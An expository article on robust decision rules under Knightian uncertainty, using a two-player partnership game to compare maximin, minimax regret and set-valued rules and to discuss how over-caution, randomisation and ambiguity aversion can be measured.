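# Over-caution and over-randomisation in robust decision rules under uncertainty about other agents

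## Choosing an action when other agents' behaviour has no known probability

A robust decision rule is a method by which an agent (a person, a firm, a robot or anything else that makes choices) can choose an action without first settling on a single probability for each possibility. The textbook method, maximising expected payoff, multiplies each possible payoff by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the largest total. Statisticians, economists and philosophers devised robust rules for agents that do not have those probabilities. Some of the rules guard against the worst case. Others let an agent move only when every belief it takes seriously favours the move. However, an agent that follows a robust rule may turn down a venture that would have turned out well, choose at random when a definite choice would do better, or find that the rule ranks no action first.

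The partnership game is a simple example of this problem. A player can join a venture or stay out. Joining yields 10 if the one other player also joins and 0 if she does not. Staying out yields 4 either way, so it is a safe action, meaning that its payoff does not depend on what others do. The payoffs are in units of utility, so they already account for any dislike of risk. If the other player joins with probability q, the expected payoff from joining is 10q. A player who knows q should therefore join when it is above 0.4 and stay out when it is below, but a player who does not know q cannot apply this rule.

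### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and other agents

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, restates the distinction by calling a variable risky if its probability distribution is known and uncertain if it is unknown. Uncertainty in this narrow sense is called Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) retells Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment about two urns. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 balls of those colours in an unknown mixture. People offered 100 dollars for a correct bet on one draw tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single probability fits both attitudes, because indifference between the colours in the unknown urn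 implies that each has a probability of one half, as in the known urn.

Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion when a dislike of risk doesn't fully explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern is robust but not universal, and some experiments suggest that it is rarer than most accounts imply. The article also describes Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation, which involves suspicion of other agents. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet probably has an advantage, and people may carry that suspicion over to the urn, as though somebody could manipulate the odds against them. A player with this suspicion could make the same choices as Ellsberg's bettors while still using ordinary probabilities.

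The suspicion is a mistake with an honest urn, but it may be right with another agent. An urn has a fixed composition, which enough draws would reveal. Another player can change her intentions, and may form them in response to a guess about the player who is trying to predict her. Suppose that she faces the same payoffs as he does in the partnership game, so she will want to join only if she thinks the chance of his joining is above 0.4. To estimate q, the probability that she joins, he therefore has to estimate how likely she thinks he is to join, before he has decided whether to do so.

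Game theory's usual solution, equilibrium, does not help much here. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player does as well as possible against what the others actually do. The symmetric game has equilibria in which both players join, both stay out, or each joins with probability 0.4, so q could be 1, 0 or 0.4. Equilibrium reasoning also assumes that the other player is rational and has guessed correctly. Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, drop that assumption and study players who are unsure whether their opponents are rational and what their opponents conjecture. Knightian uncertainty about what other agents will do is called strategic ambiguity.

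Experience is also a weaker guide than it seems. Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Cautiousness*, observe that people use past encounters to judge whether a relationship still deserves effort, and that each side's experience is usually private. A player may know how much effort he made but have little idea how the other player perceived it.

### The belief set

The robust rules all use a belief set, also called a credal set, which is the set of probability distributions that an agent treats as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens it to a committee whose members each hold one definite opinion about the odds. In the partnership game only one probability matters, so the belief set is a range for q. Suppose it runs from 0.3 to 0.9. Perhaps strangers accept such offers three times in ten in some towns and nine times in ten in others, and the player does not know which sort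 of town he is in. Joining is then worth between 3 and 9, and the safe payoff of 4 falls inside that range.

Averaging over the belief set reduces it to a single probability. Equal weight on every value from 0.3 to 0.9 gives q = 0.6, which makes joining worth 6, so a player who maximises expected payoff joins. Any other weights also reduce to one number, so a player who decides by the average chooses as if they believed only that value.

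Compte and Postlewaite describe a man, Tom, who has reason to be uneasy with that answer. Tom considers every past situation he finds relevant and arrives at the distribution that best fits his problem. He then notices that he could have reached the same distribution from far more information. His expected payoffs would be the same either way, yet he feels he should be more careful when his probabilities are little better than guesses. Assigning probabilities to those probabilities does not solve this, since he would probably have even less confidence in the second set.

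A range for q can also describe two different states of mind. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls a probability judgement "imprecise" when a person is committed to one probability but cannot say exactly what it is. Such a person should still choose as if he had a single number. Levi calls the judgement "indeterminate" when the person knows what he believes and declines to commit to a single value. The belief set affects the choice only when the judgement is indeterminate.

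*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six criteria for acting on beliefs of this kind. Different criteria can lead to different actions from the same beliefs. To state the main ones exactly, let A be the set of available actions, C the belief set, and U(a, P) the expected payoff of action a under probabilities P.

### Maximin: the best worst case

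The maximin rule, in full maxmin expected utility, ranks each action by its lowest expected payoff:

> Choose the action a in A for which the minimum of U(a, P), over all P in C, is largest.

Joining has a minimum expected payoff of 3, at q = 0.3, and staying out has a minimum of 4, so the maximin player stays out. Being allowed to randomise doesn't change his choice. If he joins with probability p, his lowest expected payoff is 4 − p, which is largest when p is zero.

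Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the reason with Ellsberg's urn example. The bettor has too little information to form a prior, a single probability distribution held in advance, so he considers a set of priors. Because he is averse to uncertainty, he values each bet at its lowest expected value over the set. Suppose he thinks the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. He then values a 100-dollar bet on black at 30 dollars, and a bet on red at the same amount. He values either bet on the known urn at 50 dollars, so he prefers the known urn for both colours, as in Ellsberg's pattern.

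The main theorem in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper gives the conditions a person must accept to choose this way. Some are routine: preferences are complete and transitive, they have no sudden jumps, and a bet that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good. Two other conditions matter more to the result.

- Certainty-independence: if a person prefers one bet to another, he still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. The standard independence condition extends this to mixing with any third bet. The authors object that it ignores hedging, since an uncertain third bet may offset the uncertainty in one of the two and not in the other.
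- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two bets, he likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

A person's preferences meet all the conditions if and only if the person ranks actions by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex belief set. Unless the person is indifferent among everything, the preferences also determine the set uniquely. The set is derived from the person's choices and need not contain every distribution that could conceivably be true, so a maximin player need not treat q = 0 as a possibility. When the set does contain every possible distribution in a statistical problem, the rule becomes the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed for experimenters without a prior.

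In the partnership game, the maximin player acts just like a pessimist who believes that q is 0.3, but the two differ in other choices. Suppose each can pay 4 for a bet that pays 10 if the other player stays out. The pessimist values the bet at 7 and buys it. The maximin player values it at 1, because the worst case for this bet is q = 0.9, and refuses. He would also refuse to pay 4 for the opposite bet, which pays 10 if the other player joins, and no single value of q explains both refusals.

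### Minimax regret: the smallest avoidable loss

Maximin gives all its weight to the belief under which an action does worst, even if the alternatives would have done hardly any better there. In the partnership game, a player who joins when q is 0.3 gives up only 1 compared with staying out. A player who stays out when q is 0.9 gives up 5. Those who prefer to count losses of this kind, which a different choice would have avoided, use the minimax regret rule that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954. The regret of action a under P is its shortfall from the best available action:

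> R(a, P) = [the largest U(b, P) over all b in A] − U(a, P).
>
> The decision-maker chooses the action a whose maximum R(a, P) over all P in C is smallest.

A player who must pick a definite action therefore joins, since joining has a maximum regret of 1 and staying out has a maximum regret of 5. He can do better by this standard if he may randomise. Let him join with probability p. When q is 0.9 joining is best, and he misses 5 whenever he stays out, so his regret is 5(1 − p). When q is 0.3 staying out is best, and he loses 1 whenever he joins, so his regret is p. Values of q in between never produce a larger regret than both ends. Raising p lowers the regret at one end and raises it at the other, and the maximum is smallest where the two are equal:

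> 5(1 − p) = p, so p = 5/6.

The minimax regret player joins with probability 5/6, and his maximum regret falls from 1 to 5/6.

That figure depends on the convention for when to count regret. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) compares several versions of minimax regret. In a *Theory and Decision* article from the same year, Stoye (2011) considers a decision maker who faces several possible models of the world. Each model supplies objective probabilities, but the models themselves have no probabilities. If each value of q is such a model, it is natural to calculate expected payoffs first and then count regret once for each q, which gives 5/6.

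The alternative is to calculate regret separately for each outcome. If the other player joins, staying out has a regret of 6; if she does not, joining has a regret of 4. Setting 6(1 − p) equal to 4p gives p = 3/5. This is equivalent to letting q range from 0 to 1. Another variant, minimax expected regret, averages these regrets under each q and then finds the worst q. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) develops a weighted form for sets of probability measures. The unweighted form also gives 3/5 in the partnership game, even with the narrower range for q. Two players with the same payoffs and beliefs can therefore both use a rule called "minimax regret" and still randomise differently, because they calculate regret differently.

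Regret also has the odd property that an option nobody takes can change the choice among the rest, because regret measures each action against the best one available. In the partnership game, for example, suppose there is also a rival project that pays 14 if the other player stays out and nothing if she joins. At q = 0.3 the rival project is worth 9.8, so joining has a regret of 6.8 and staying out has a regret of 5.8. At q = 0.9 joining has no regret, staying out has a regret of 5, and the rival project has a regret of 7.6. Adding the project therefore switches a player restricted to definite actions from joining to staying out, which has the smallest maximum regret of the three, at 5.8. Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Stoye treats such violations as the behavioural mark of ambiguity. Under maximin, a new option cannot shift a player between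 joining and staying out, because each action's minimum does not depend on what else is available.

### Set-valued rules: when the beliefs disagree

Maximin and minimax regret can rank joining against staying out even when the beliefs in the set point different ways. A set-valued rule does not force that comparison: it may return several permitted actions, or leave two actions unranked. Bewley proposed the best-known version in a Yale discussion paper of 1986 that a journal published sixteen years later. His rule asks for unanimity:

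> Action a is preferred to action b if and only if U(a, P) > U(b, P) for every P in C.

Joining is better than staying out when q is above 0.4 and worse when q is below 0.4. The range from 0.3 to 0.9 includes both kinds of values, so the player prefers neither action. Bewley then assumes inertia, meaning that a person leaves the status quo only for something he prefers. A player who has not yet joined therefore stays out, but if he had already joined and was considering whether to withdraw, he would stay in, with the same payoffs and beliefs.

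Being unable to rank two actions is different from being indifferent between them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test. A small improvement to one option is enough to make an indifferent person choose it, but may not be enough for a person who cannot rank the options. If the payoff of a successful partnership rises from 10 to 11, joining is worth between 3.3 and 9.9. That range still includes 4, so Bewley's player does not switch. The payoff would have to exceed 13.3 for joining to be better at every q in the range. An expected-payoff player who was indifferent at q = 0.4 would join if the payoff rose by 1, or even by 0.1.

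Bewley argues that when people know the probabilities and repeat a gamble often, it would be foolish to ignore expected values, because they approximate what people actually receive. He finds no comparable argument for requiring a person to be able to rank every pair of gambles when the probabilities are unknown. He defines a rational person as someone who does the best he can, using reason and the available information, to further his own interests, which is possible without having a preference about everything.

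The observational argument is that people bet less often than the orthodox theory implies. On that theory, two people with the same aims and information who make different decisions must hold different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet with each other. Yet people disagree every day and seldom bet outside casinos and race tracks. Under the unanimity rule, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability one assigns to it exceeds the highest the other assigns, which may be rare.

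Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. Without it, he says, choices between unranked actions would be arbitrary. He grants that maximin preferences are probably more convenient as a foundation for statistics, but objects that they do not lead to the economic behaviour that originally interested him.

The philosopher Isaac Levi starts from a different test. An action is permitted, or "E-admissible", if it comes out best under at least one belief in the set:

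> Action a is permitted if and only if there is some P in C for which U(a, P) ≥ U(b, P) for every b in A.

Joining is best at q = 0.6 and staying out is best at q = 0.35, so Levi's rule permits both, and expected payoff cannot settle the choice between them. The player may then use a secondary criterion. One that Levi discusses is security, which picks the permitted action with the highest minimum expected payoff, here staying out. Levi does not require this criterion, and he does not regard it as pessimism, because the player applies it only after using all the guidance his beliefs provide. Levi defends the main rule by analogy with ordinary belief. Just as a person should not judge a proposition true once he has ruled it out as impossible, he should not accept an action that is not best under any belief he still allows.

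With two actions, Levi's and Bewley's rules detect the same disagreement among beliefs about which action is better. With three, the rules can differ. In Levi's example, gamble G1 wins 55 dollars if a hypothesis is true and loses 45 if it is false, G2 has those payoffs reversed, and a third option, R, is to decline both. The chance x that the hypothesis is true may be anything from 0 to 1. G1 is worth 100x − 45 and G2 is worth 55 − 100x. These values always add up to 10, so at every x at least one gamble is worth 5 or more. Levi's rule therefore excludes declining, which is never best. Bewley's unanimity comparison does not exclude it, because neither gamble beats it at every x. A maximin player restricted to these three options declines, since zero is better than a possible expected loss of 45.

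If the gambles instead win 45 and lose 55, declining is best whenever x lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and Levi permits all three options. In both versions, no option ranks above another when they are compared in pairs, so someone who looks only at pairs treats the two problems alike. Levi thinks this discards information that matters to the choice, namely how much better or worse each option is.

### Over-caution, over-randomisation and paralysis

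The provisional benchmark is the expected-payoff player with q = 0.6, who joins and has an expected payoff of 6. Each of the other players does worse than he does in a different way.

The maximin player stays out and receives 4. This is over-caution, which means choosing the safe action when a stated benchmark favours the uncertain one. The minimax regret player joins with probability 5/6, for an expected payoff of 5⅔. This is over-randomisation, which means mixing between actions when the benchmark favours a single action.

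Bewley's player, if he has not yet joined, also ends up with 4. Unlike the maximin player, he stays out because he has found nothing he prefers to doing nothing, not because he thinks staying out is better. This is called paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Williamson, who takes the prospect of paralysis as evidence against belief sets. The article replies that belief sets were adopted partly to allow for options a person cannot compare, so a person who uses them should expect some comparisons to give no answer. Levi's rule partly avoids this objection because it permits both joining and staying out, but the player still needs another reason to choose between them.

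All three verdicts depend on the figure of 0.6. If the true chance is 0.3, joining is worth only 3, and the two players who stayed out have done better than the one who joined.

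## How to tell too much caution from enough

The benchmark of 0.6 came from giving equal weight to every value of q between 0.3 and 0.9. A player with no single probability in mind has no reason to accept those weights, so he can reject the verdict that he was too cautious. His choice alone doesn't show whether he was, because almost any cautious choice is best under some belief.

### Why one cautious choice proves little

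Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, compared statistical procedures by their risk, the expected loss from wrong decisions in each possible state of the world. A procedure is a Bayes solution if it minimises average risk under some prior. Wald proved, under weak conditions, that for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution whose risk is at least as low in every state. A statistician therefore loses nothing by considering only Bayes solutions.

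*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's approach under Knightian uncertainty always chooses as if he were maximising expected payoff under a single belief, even if he uses the maximin rule. His preferences may still be ones that no single belief can represent.

The partnership game shows why. If the player joins with probability p, his expected payoff is 4 + p(10q − 4). Imagine an opponent who picks q from the belief set to hurt him. When the player may choose any p and the belief set is closed and convex, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that it makes no difference who moves first:

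> max over p of min over q of [4 + p(10q − 4)] = min over q of max over p of [4 + p(10q − 4)] = 4

The left side is the maximin player's problem, which he solves by staying out. On the right, the opponent limits the player's payoff to 4 by choosing any q from 0.3 to 0.4, and staying out is a best reply to each of those values. An observer who sees a player stay out can conclude only that the choice fits some q of 0.4 or less. Randomising is no more revealing, because the minimax regret player's choice to join with probability 5/6 also fits a belief that q is exactly 0.4, which would make a player indifferent between joining, staying out and any mixture of the two.

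The result depends on whether the player can randomise. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) explain this in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* with a variant of Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. A person can bet on white from the known urn, or on either white or black from the unknown urn. No single belief justifies betting on the known urn, because under any belief at least one colour in the unknown urn has a probability of at least one half. A maximin player may still choose that bet. But if he can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, he wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so he no longer wants the 49 per cent bet.

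The player must also be able to commit to the coin's result. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, point out that once the coin has landed, the player again faces a bet on a single colour with unknown odds. If he is ambiguity averse, he will want to toss again, and he may end up choosing the known urn instead. The equivalence therefore applies to a choice made once, in advance.

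### What several choices can show

A second choice can show that a player isn't acting on a fixed estimate of q, even if the first choice fits one. The maximin player refuses to pay 4 for a bet that the other player will join, which fits only a q of 0.4 or less. He also refuses to pay 4 for the opposite bet, which fits only a q of 0.6 or more, so no single q explains both refusals. The minimax regret player can be identified if the payoff from a successful partnership rises to 10.1. Someone who believes that q is 0.4 then joins for certain, while the minimax regret player joins with probability 0.84.

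Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, apply this idea to an investment experiment. Participants divide a budget among three assets, each of which pays out in a different state. They know that one state has a probability of 1/3, but not how the other two split the remaining 2/3. Suppose a person buys more of the known-probability asset than of an ambiguous asset that costs less. Under a single belief, this makes sense only if the cheaper asset's state has a probability below 1/3. If the two ambiguous assets then swap prices and the person does the same again, the other ambiguous state must also have a probability below 1/3, but then the two probabilities can't add up to 2/3.

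With many rounds of data, Dembo and colleagues can measure how large such contradictions are. They calculate how far they would have to shrink every budget before a person's choices fitted a given theory. A score of 0.95 means that the person wasted up to 5 per cent of the budget through inconsistent choices. They then compare the score for theories that allow only one belief with the score for theories that allow several. These scores measure how well a theory fits, not whether the person is too cautious. A consistent pessimist could score a perfect 1 and still turn down every good partnership.

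Several choices are informative only if the person treats each one separately. Suppose an experimenter offers the partnership player both bets and will honour one, picked at random. If he accepts both, he pays 4 for an expected 5, whatever q is. A maximin player who sees the two offers as one decision accepts both, and the contradiction disappears. Kuzmics (2014), in *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty*, shows more generally that if people can choose by throwing dice, no experiment can test more than whether they evaluate known probabilities by expected utility. For this reason Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang let each participant make only one choice that counted.

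Greinecker and Kuzmics find the same hedge in financial markets. Suppose an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader thinks the chance of 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. The asset's expected value is then between −1/2 and 1/2, and at any price strictly between these values a maximin trader neither buys nor sells. A trader with a single belief is willing to abstain at only one price. Now suppose the maximin trader must leave instructions before he knows the price, which is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.2 and is independent of the asset's final value. Buying at −0.2 and selling at 0.2 earns 0.2 on average whatever the asset turns out to be worth, so he prefers that to abstaining. His beliefs and decision rule are the same as before, but he now trades because he commits before seeing the price.

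### Yardsticks

To call a choice over-cautious, an observer needs information beyond the choice itself, such as the true value of q or a central estimate of it. The table gives figures for three ways of playing the partnership game when q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

| | Stay out | Join with probability 5/6 | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against a player who knows that q = 0.3 | 0 | 5/6 | 1 |
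| Loss against a player who knows that q = 0.9 | 5 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Expected payoff at q = 0.6 | 4 | 5⅔ | 6 |
| Lowest expected payoff | 4 | 3⅙ | 3 |

**Loss against an informed player** is the regret of the previous section, max(10q, 4) minus the player's own expected payoff, calculated by an observer who uses the actual q. Staying out loses 5 at q = 0.9 and saves 1 at q = 0.3, so the observer needs to know how common each case is to weigh the loss against the saving. If q is 0.9 in a share w of towns and 0.3 in the rest, staying out does worse on average when 5w > 1 − w, or w > 1/6. A researcher can often find w by counting afterwards, but the player could not do so before choosing.

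**The price of robustness.** *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits this measure to Bertsimas and Sim. It is the performance that a robust plan gives up in the nominal scenario, which is the central case around which the planner varies the uncertain quantities. With q = 0.6 as the nominal case, staying out gives up 2. In return it raises the lowest expected payoff from 3 to 4, so the player pays 2 units of average payoff for each unit of worst-case payoff. If q̂ is the central estimate, above 0.4, and q_L is the lowest value in the belief set, below 0.4, then

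> average payoff given up per unit of worst-case payoff gained = (10q̂ − 4) / (4 − 10q_L).

If the lowest value were 0.39 instead of 0.3, staying out would still give up 2 but would protect the player against a loss of only 0.1. The player would give up 20 times the loss avoided, and even a prudent person might call that too much.

In some problems, a little caution sacrifices little average reward. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study worst-case maximisation with a concave reward function, which has diminishing returns, and a parameter that sets the degree of robustness. They find that a small amount of robustness substantially reduces the variance of the reward on new data, while its effect on the average reward is almost an order of magnitude smaller. In the partnership game, joining with probability p is worth 4 +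 2p at q = 0.6 and at least 4 − p in the worst case, so even a small reduction in p gives up two units of expected value for each unit it adds to the worst case. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes how to trace the whole frontier between performance and robustness, which helps a planner find the problems where protection sacrifices a lot of performance.

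The amount of protection also depends on whose belief set the observer uses. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) illustrates this with a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. In one case, an order chosen to be robust over one set of distributions had a higher worst-case cost over another set than an order based on the sample average. The reverse was also true. Similarly, an observer who is sure that q is at least 0.5 calculates that the lowest expected payoff from joining is 5. To him, the player who stays out for a payoff of 4 has given up worst-case payoff too.

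**Excess use of the safe action.** An experimenter can run the same game with known and unknown probabilities and subtract one frequency from the other:

> excess caution = share choosing the safe action when q is unknown − share choosing it when q is known.

The measured excess of caution depends on which known values of q are used for comparison. A maximin player who knows that q = 0.6 never stays out, but he always does when q is unknown, so the excess is 1. If the known values are instead spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, he stays out for the sixth of them below 0.4, and the excess falls to 5/6. The minimax regret player stays out one time in six when q is unknown, so his excess against the same spread is zero. But counting safe actions doesn't show that he averages 5⅔, while a player who knows q averages about 6.08 by staying out only when q is below 0.4.

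To check for over-randomisation, the observer can compare the best result a rule can achieve with and without a coin, measured by the quantity the rule maximises or minimises. A coin never helps an expected-payoff player, because the value of a mixture lies between the values of its parts. In the partnership game it doesn't help the maximin player either, but it reduces the minimax regret player's maximum regret by 1/6. A coin helps more with Levi's first pair of gambles. A maximin player without a coin declines both, but their values always add up to 10, so choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 5.

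*Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) describes work by Delage and Saif that sets bounds on this improvement for a broad class of worst-case problems. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) studies a planner who blocks parts of a network that an opponent wants to use. A fixed plan is often best for this planner, but when randomising helps, the gain is significant. Randomising can improve the result by the rule's own standard and still worsen it by another. The minimax regret player gains 1/6 by his rule's standard but loses 1/3 of a unit of average payoff at q = 0.6.

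### Other reasons for staying out

All these figures assume that the observer knows the player's payoffs in utility, but in an experiment he usually knows only the payoffs in money. Suppose the payoffs are 10 and 4 euros and the player's utility is the square root of the money. Joining is then better only if q is above 0.632. A player who firmly believes that q is 0.6 stays out because of risk aversion, not ambiguity.

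Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) show in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* how closely risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can resemble each other. A player who cannot randomise can take 1/3 for certain or choose one of two bets, which pay 1 in opposite states and nothing otherwise. If he is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity, he never takes the certain payoff, because one of the bets always has an expected value of at least 1/2. If he stays neutral towards ambiguity but values an amount c at c^(1/θ), where a higher θ means more risk aversion, the certain payoff becomes a best choice under some belief once θ reaches about 1.58. The threshold is the same if he is neutral towards risk and the same curve represents his aversion to ambiguity.

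A player may also have a precise but pessimistic belief, for instance that q is 0.3. He may believe this because he expects the other player to be cautious. If he thinks that half of all strangers are too cautious ever to join and that the rest join seven times in ten, then q is 0.35 and he is right to stay out. An experimenter who raises the safe payoff to see when the player stops joining can make this problem worse, because the player may expect the higher payoff to tempt the other player too.

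Finally, he may hate being let down. If the hurt of a failed partnership lowers his payoff by another 6, joining is worth 16q − 6, and he needs q above 0.625. Bohnet and Zeckhauser tried to measure this dislike with a trust game. If the first player declines to trust, both players get 10. If she trusts, the second player can either leave them with 15 each or take 22 and leave her 8. The first player states the lowest share of trustworthy partners at which she would trust, and the experimenter compares her answer with the answers people give when chance, rather than a partner, decides the outcome. Bohnet and Zeckhauser argued that her attitude to ambiguity could not affect her answer, since she is only naming a cutoff.

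Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, reply that this holds only if she considers each possible share in isolation, which people often fail to do. They calculate the answers of a player who does not dislike betrayal. If she maximises expected utility, she answers 0.25 in both versions. If she is ambiguity averse and more pessimistic about partners than about chance, she may answer 0.73 with a partner and 0.39 with chance. An observer using Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method would mistake that gap for betrayal aversion.

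Randomising is also hard to interpret because it can have several causes. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) distinguishes people who randomise because they are indifferent from those who want a hedge and those who cannot rank the options. Its method identifies the choices that broad classes of complete preferences could produce, and any choice outside that set indicates an inability to rank. Some apparent mixing isn't deliberate. Adeney, at the California Institute of Technology, finds that most of it in his experiment fits noisy choice.

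### Matching probabilities

Li and colleagues separate several of these explanations by measuring matching probabilities. An event's matching probability is the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds as good as winning the same prize if the event happens. If someone is indifferent between winning 15 euros if a partner joins and winning 15 euros with a known probability of 0.3, his matching probability for joining is 0.3. Risk aversion doesn't affect this number for someone who evaluates known chances by expected utility, because both bets offer the same prize.

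In the partnership game, the pessimist who believes that q is 0.3 has matching probabilities of 0.3 for the other player joining and 0.7 for her staying out, which add up to 1. The maximin player judges each bet by its own worst case, so his are 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 0.4, which is short of 1 by 0.6, the width of his range for q. A belief about the other player's caution changes how an ambiguity-neutral person divides the total between the two events but leaves the total at 1.

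Two events are enough to detect ambiguity aversion. Li and colleagues use three, such as a partner's three possible actions, to measure insensitivity as well. An insensitive person fails to distinguish enough between different middling likelihoods, as though everything uncertain were close to fifty-fifty. Let m_s be the average matching probability of the three single events and m_c the average for the three pairs ("A or B", "A or C" and "B or C"). The indices, which Baillon and colleagues introduced in 2018, are

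> ambiguity aversion: b = 1 − (m_s + m_c)
>
> insensitivity: a = 3 × [1/3 − (m_c − m_s)].

These formulas don't require the researcher to know what the person believes. For an ambiguity-neutral person, the probabilities of the three single events add up to 1, so their average, m_s, is 1/3. Each event appears in two of the pairs, so the pairs' probabilities add up to 2 and their average, m_c, is 2/3. Both indices are then zero whatever the person's beliefs. Someone with m_s = 0.4 and m_c = 0.6 has b = 0 and a = 0.4, which means he has no general dislike of ambiguity but overvalues unlikely events and undervalues likely ones. A maximin player can have both indices above zero. If he values every event at 80 per cent of its estimated probability, a and b are both 0.2.

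Li and colleagues found each matching probability by offering a choice between the uncertain bet and one with a known chance of winning. They started the known chance at 0.5 and adjusted it after each answer. Four choices narrowed the matching probability to within 0.03. Beforehand, each participant drew a sealed envelope containing the one question that would count, so nobody could gain by misreporting. The bets were separate from the game's payoffs and did not disturb play.

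Detecting a dislike of betrayal requires a further comparison. Li and colleagues had some participants bet on a hidden mark on a card, some on which snack a partner would choose, and some on a partner's move in a trust game. The snack bet involves another person but no betrayal, so a dislike of betrayal should appear as a difference between the snack bet and the trust game. The researchers found no such difference in ambiguity aversion.

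The indices describe a person's attitude but do not determine whether the resulting action was a mistake. A player with b = 0 can stay out because his belief is badly wrong, and a player with b = 0.6 can be right to stay out in a town where almost nobody joins.

### The dispute over the benchmark

A Bayesian always judges caution against a single belief. In *Classical subjective expected utility*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2013) describe how to do this even when the only objective information is a set of possible models, as in Wald's work. The decision-maker puts one subjective prior over the models and maximises expected utility. A Bayesian can also use Wald's theorem to criticise the cautious player, who acted as if q were at most 0.4 although his own range runs up to 0.9. The Bayesian would say that he should either defend that belief or join.

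The defender of robust rules answers that the player holds no such belief. When he refuses to bet that the other player will stay out, he acts as if q were at least 0.6, so the supposed belief changes with the offer. Average payoff isn't a neutral test either, because calculating it requires the prior that the player lacks. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, present robust optimisation as a method for a decision-maker who doesn't assume that he knows the true distribution and instead hedges against a chosen set of them. The Bayesian can reply that choosing the set is also a judgement. A player who widens his range without good reason can justify almost any amount of caution.

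Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang count a choice as normatively appealing if the person still makes it after thorough reflection. They test this by explaining the coin hedge to participants before the participants choose. Bayesians and most defenders of robust rules do agree that it is a mistake to choose an action when another available option does better in every state. Taking the 49 per cent bet is such a mistake if a binding coin toss is available. Staying out of the partnership game is not, because joining does worse if the other player stays out.

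Records of what other players did can narrow the disagreement. If q turns out to have been 0.9 in five-sixths of towns and 0.3 in the rest, players who stayed out earned 4 less on average than they would have by joining. A defender of robust rules can accept that figure and still deny that a player without those records chose badly.

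## Theory of worst-case rules: why players choose the safe action

The maximin player in the partnership game took his range for q, from 0.3 to 0.9, as given. But q depends on the other player, who may be just as unsure about him. If she also guards against the worst case, she is less likely to join, which gives him more reason to stay out. To work out what both players will end up doing, theorists need a definition of equilibrium for players who don't assign a single probability to each other's choices.

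### Equilibrium under ambiguity

Ordinary (Nash) equilibrium assumes that each player predicts the others correctly. Dow and Werlang, in *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, proposed one of the first versions for players who face ambiguity. Each player's beliefs are a capacity, which gives each event a weight but lets the weights of an event and its opposite add up to less than 1. The maximin player's matching probabilities, 0.3 for the other player joining and 0.1 for her staying out, are weights of this kind. A partnership player with such beliefs values joining at 10 times the weight he gives to the other player joining.

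As in Nash's definition, each player does the best he can by his own evaluation and expects the others to do the same, but under the new definition he may lack confidence in that expectation. *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006) expresses this through the "support" of a player's beliefs, the strategies that he believes his opponents will play. Every strategy in the support must be a best reply for the opponent who would use it. Strategies outside the support can still lower his valuation of an action, because he may doubt that his opponents are rational or that he has understood the game.

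Rival definitions of equilibrium differ mainly in which strategies they include in the support of a player's beliefs. Dow and Werlang use a smallest set of strategies for which the remaining strategies together have zero weight. Marinacci (2000) includes each strategy that has positive weight on its own. If a player gives joining and staying out zero weight each, Marinacci's support is empty, while Dow and Werlang's can be either strategy. Lo (1996) includes every strategy that could affect the player's evaluation. Since all of these must be best replies, Lo's equilibria differ little from Nash equilibria.

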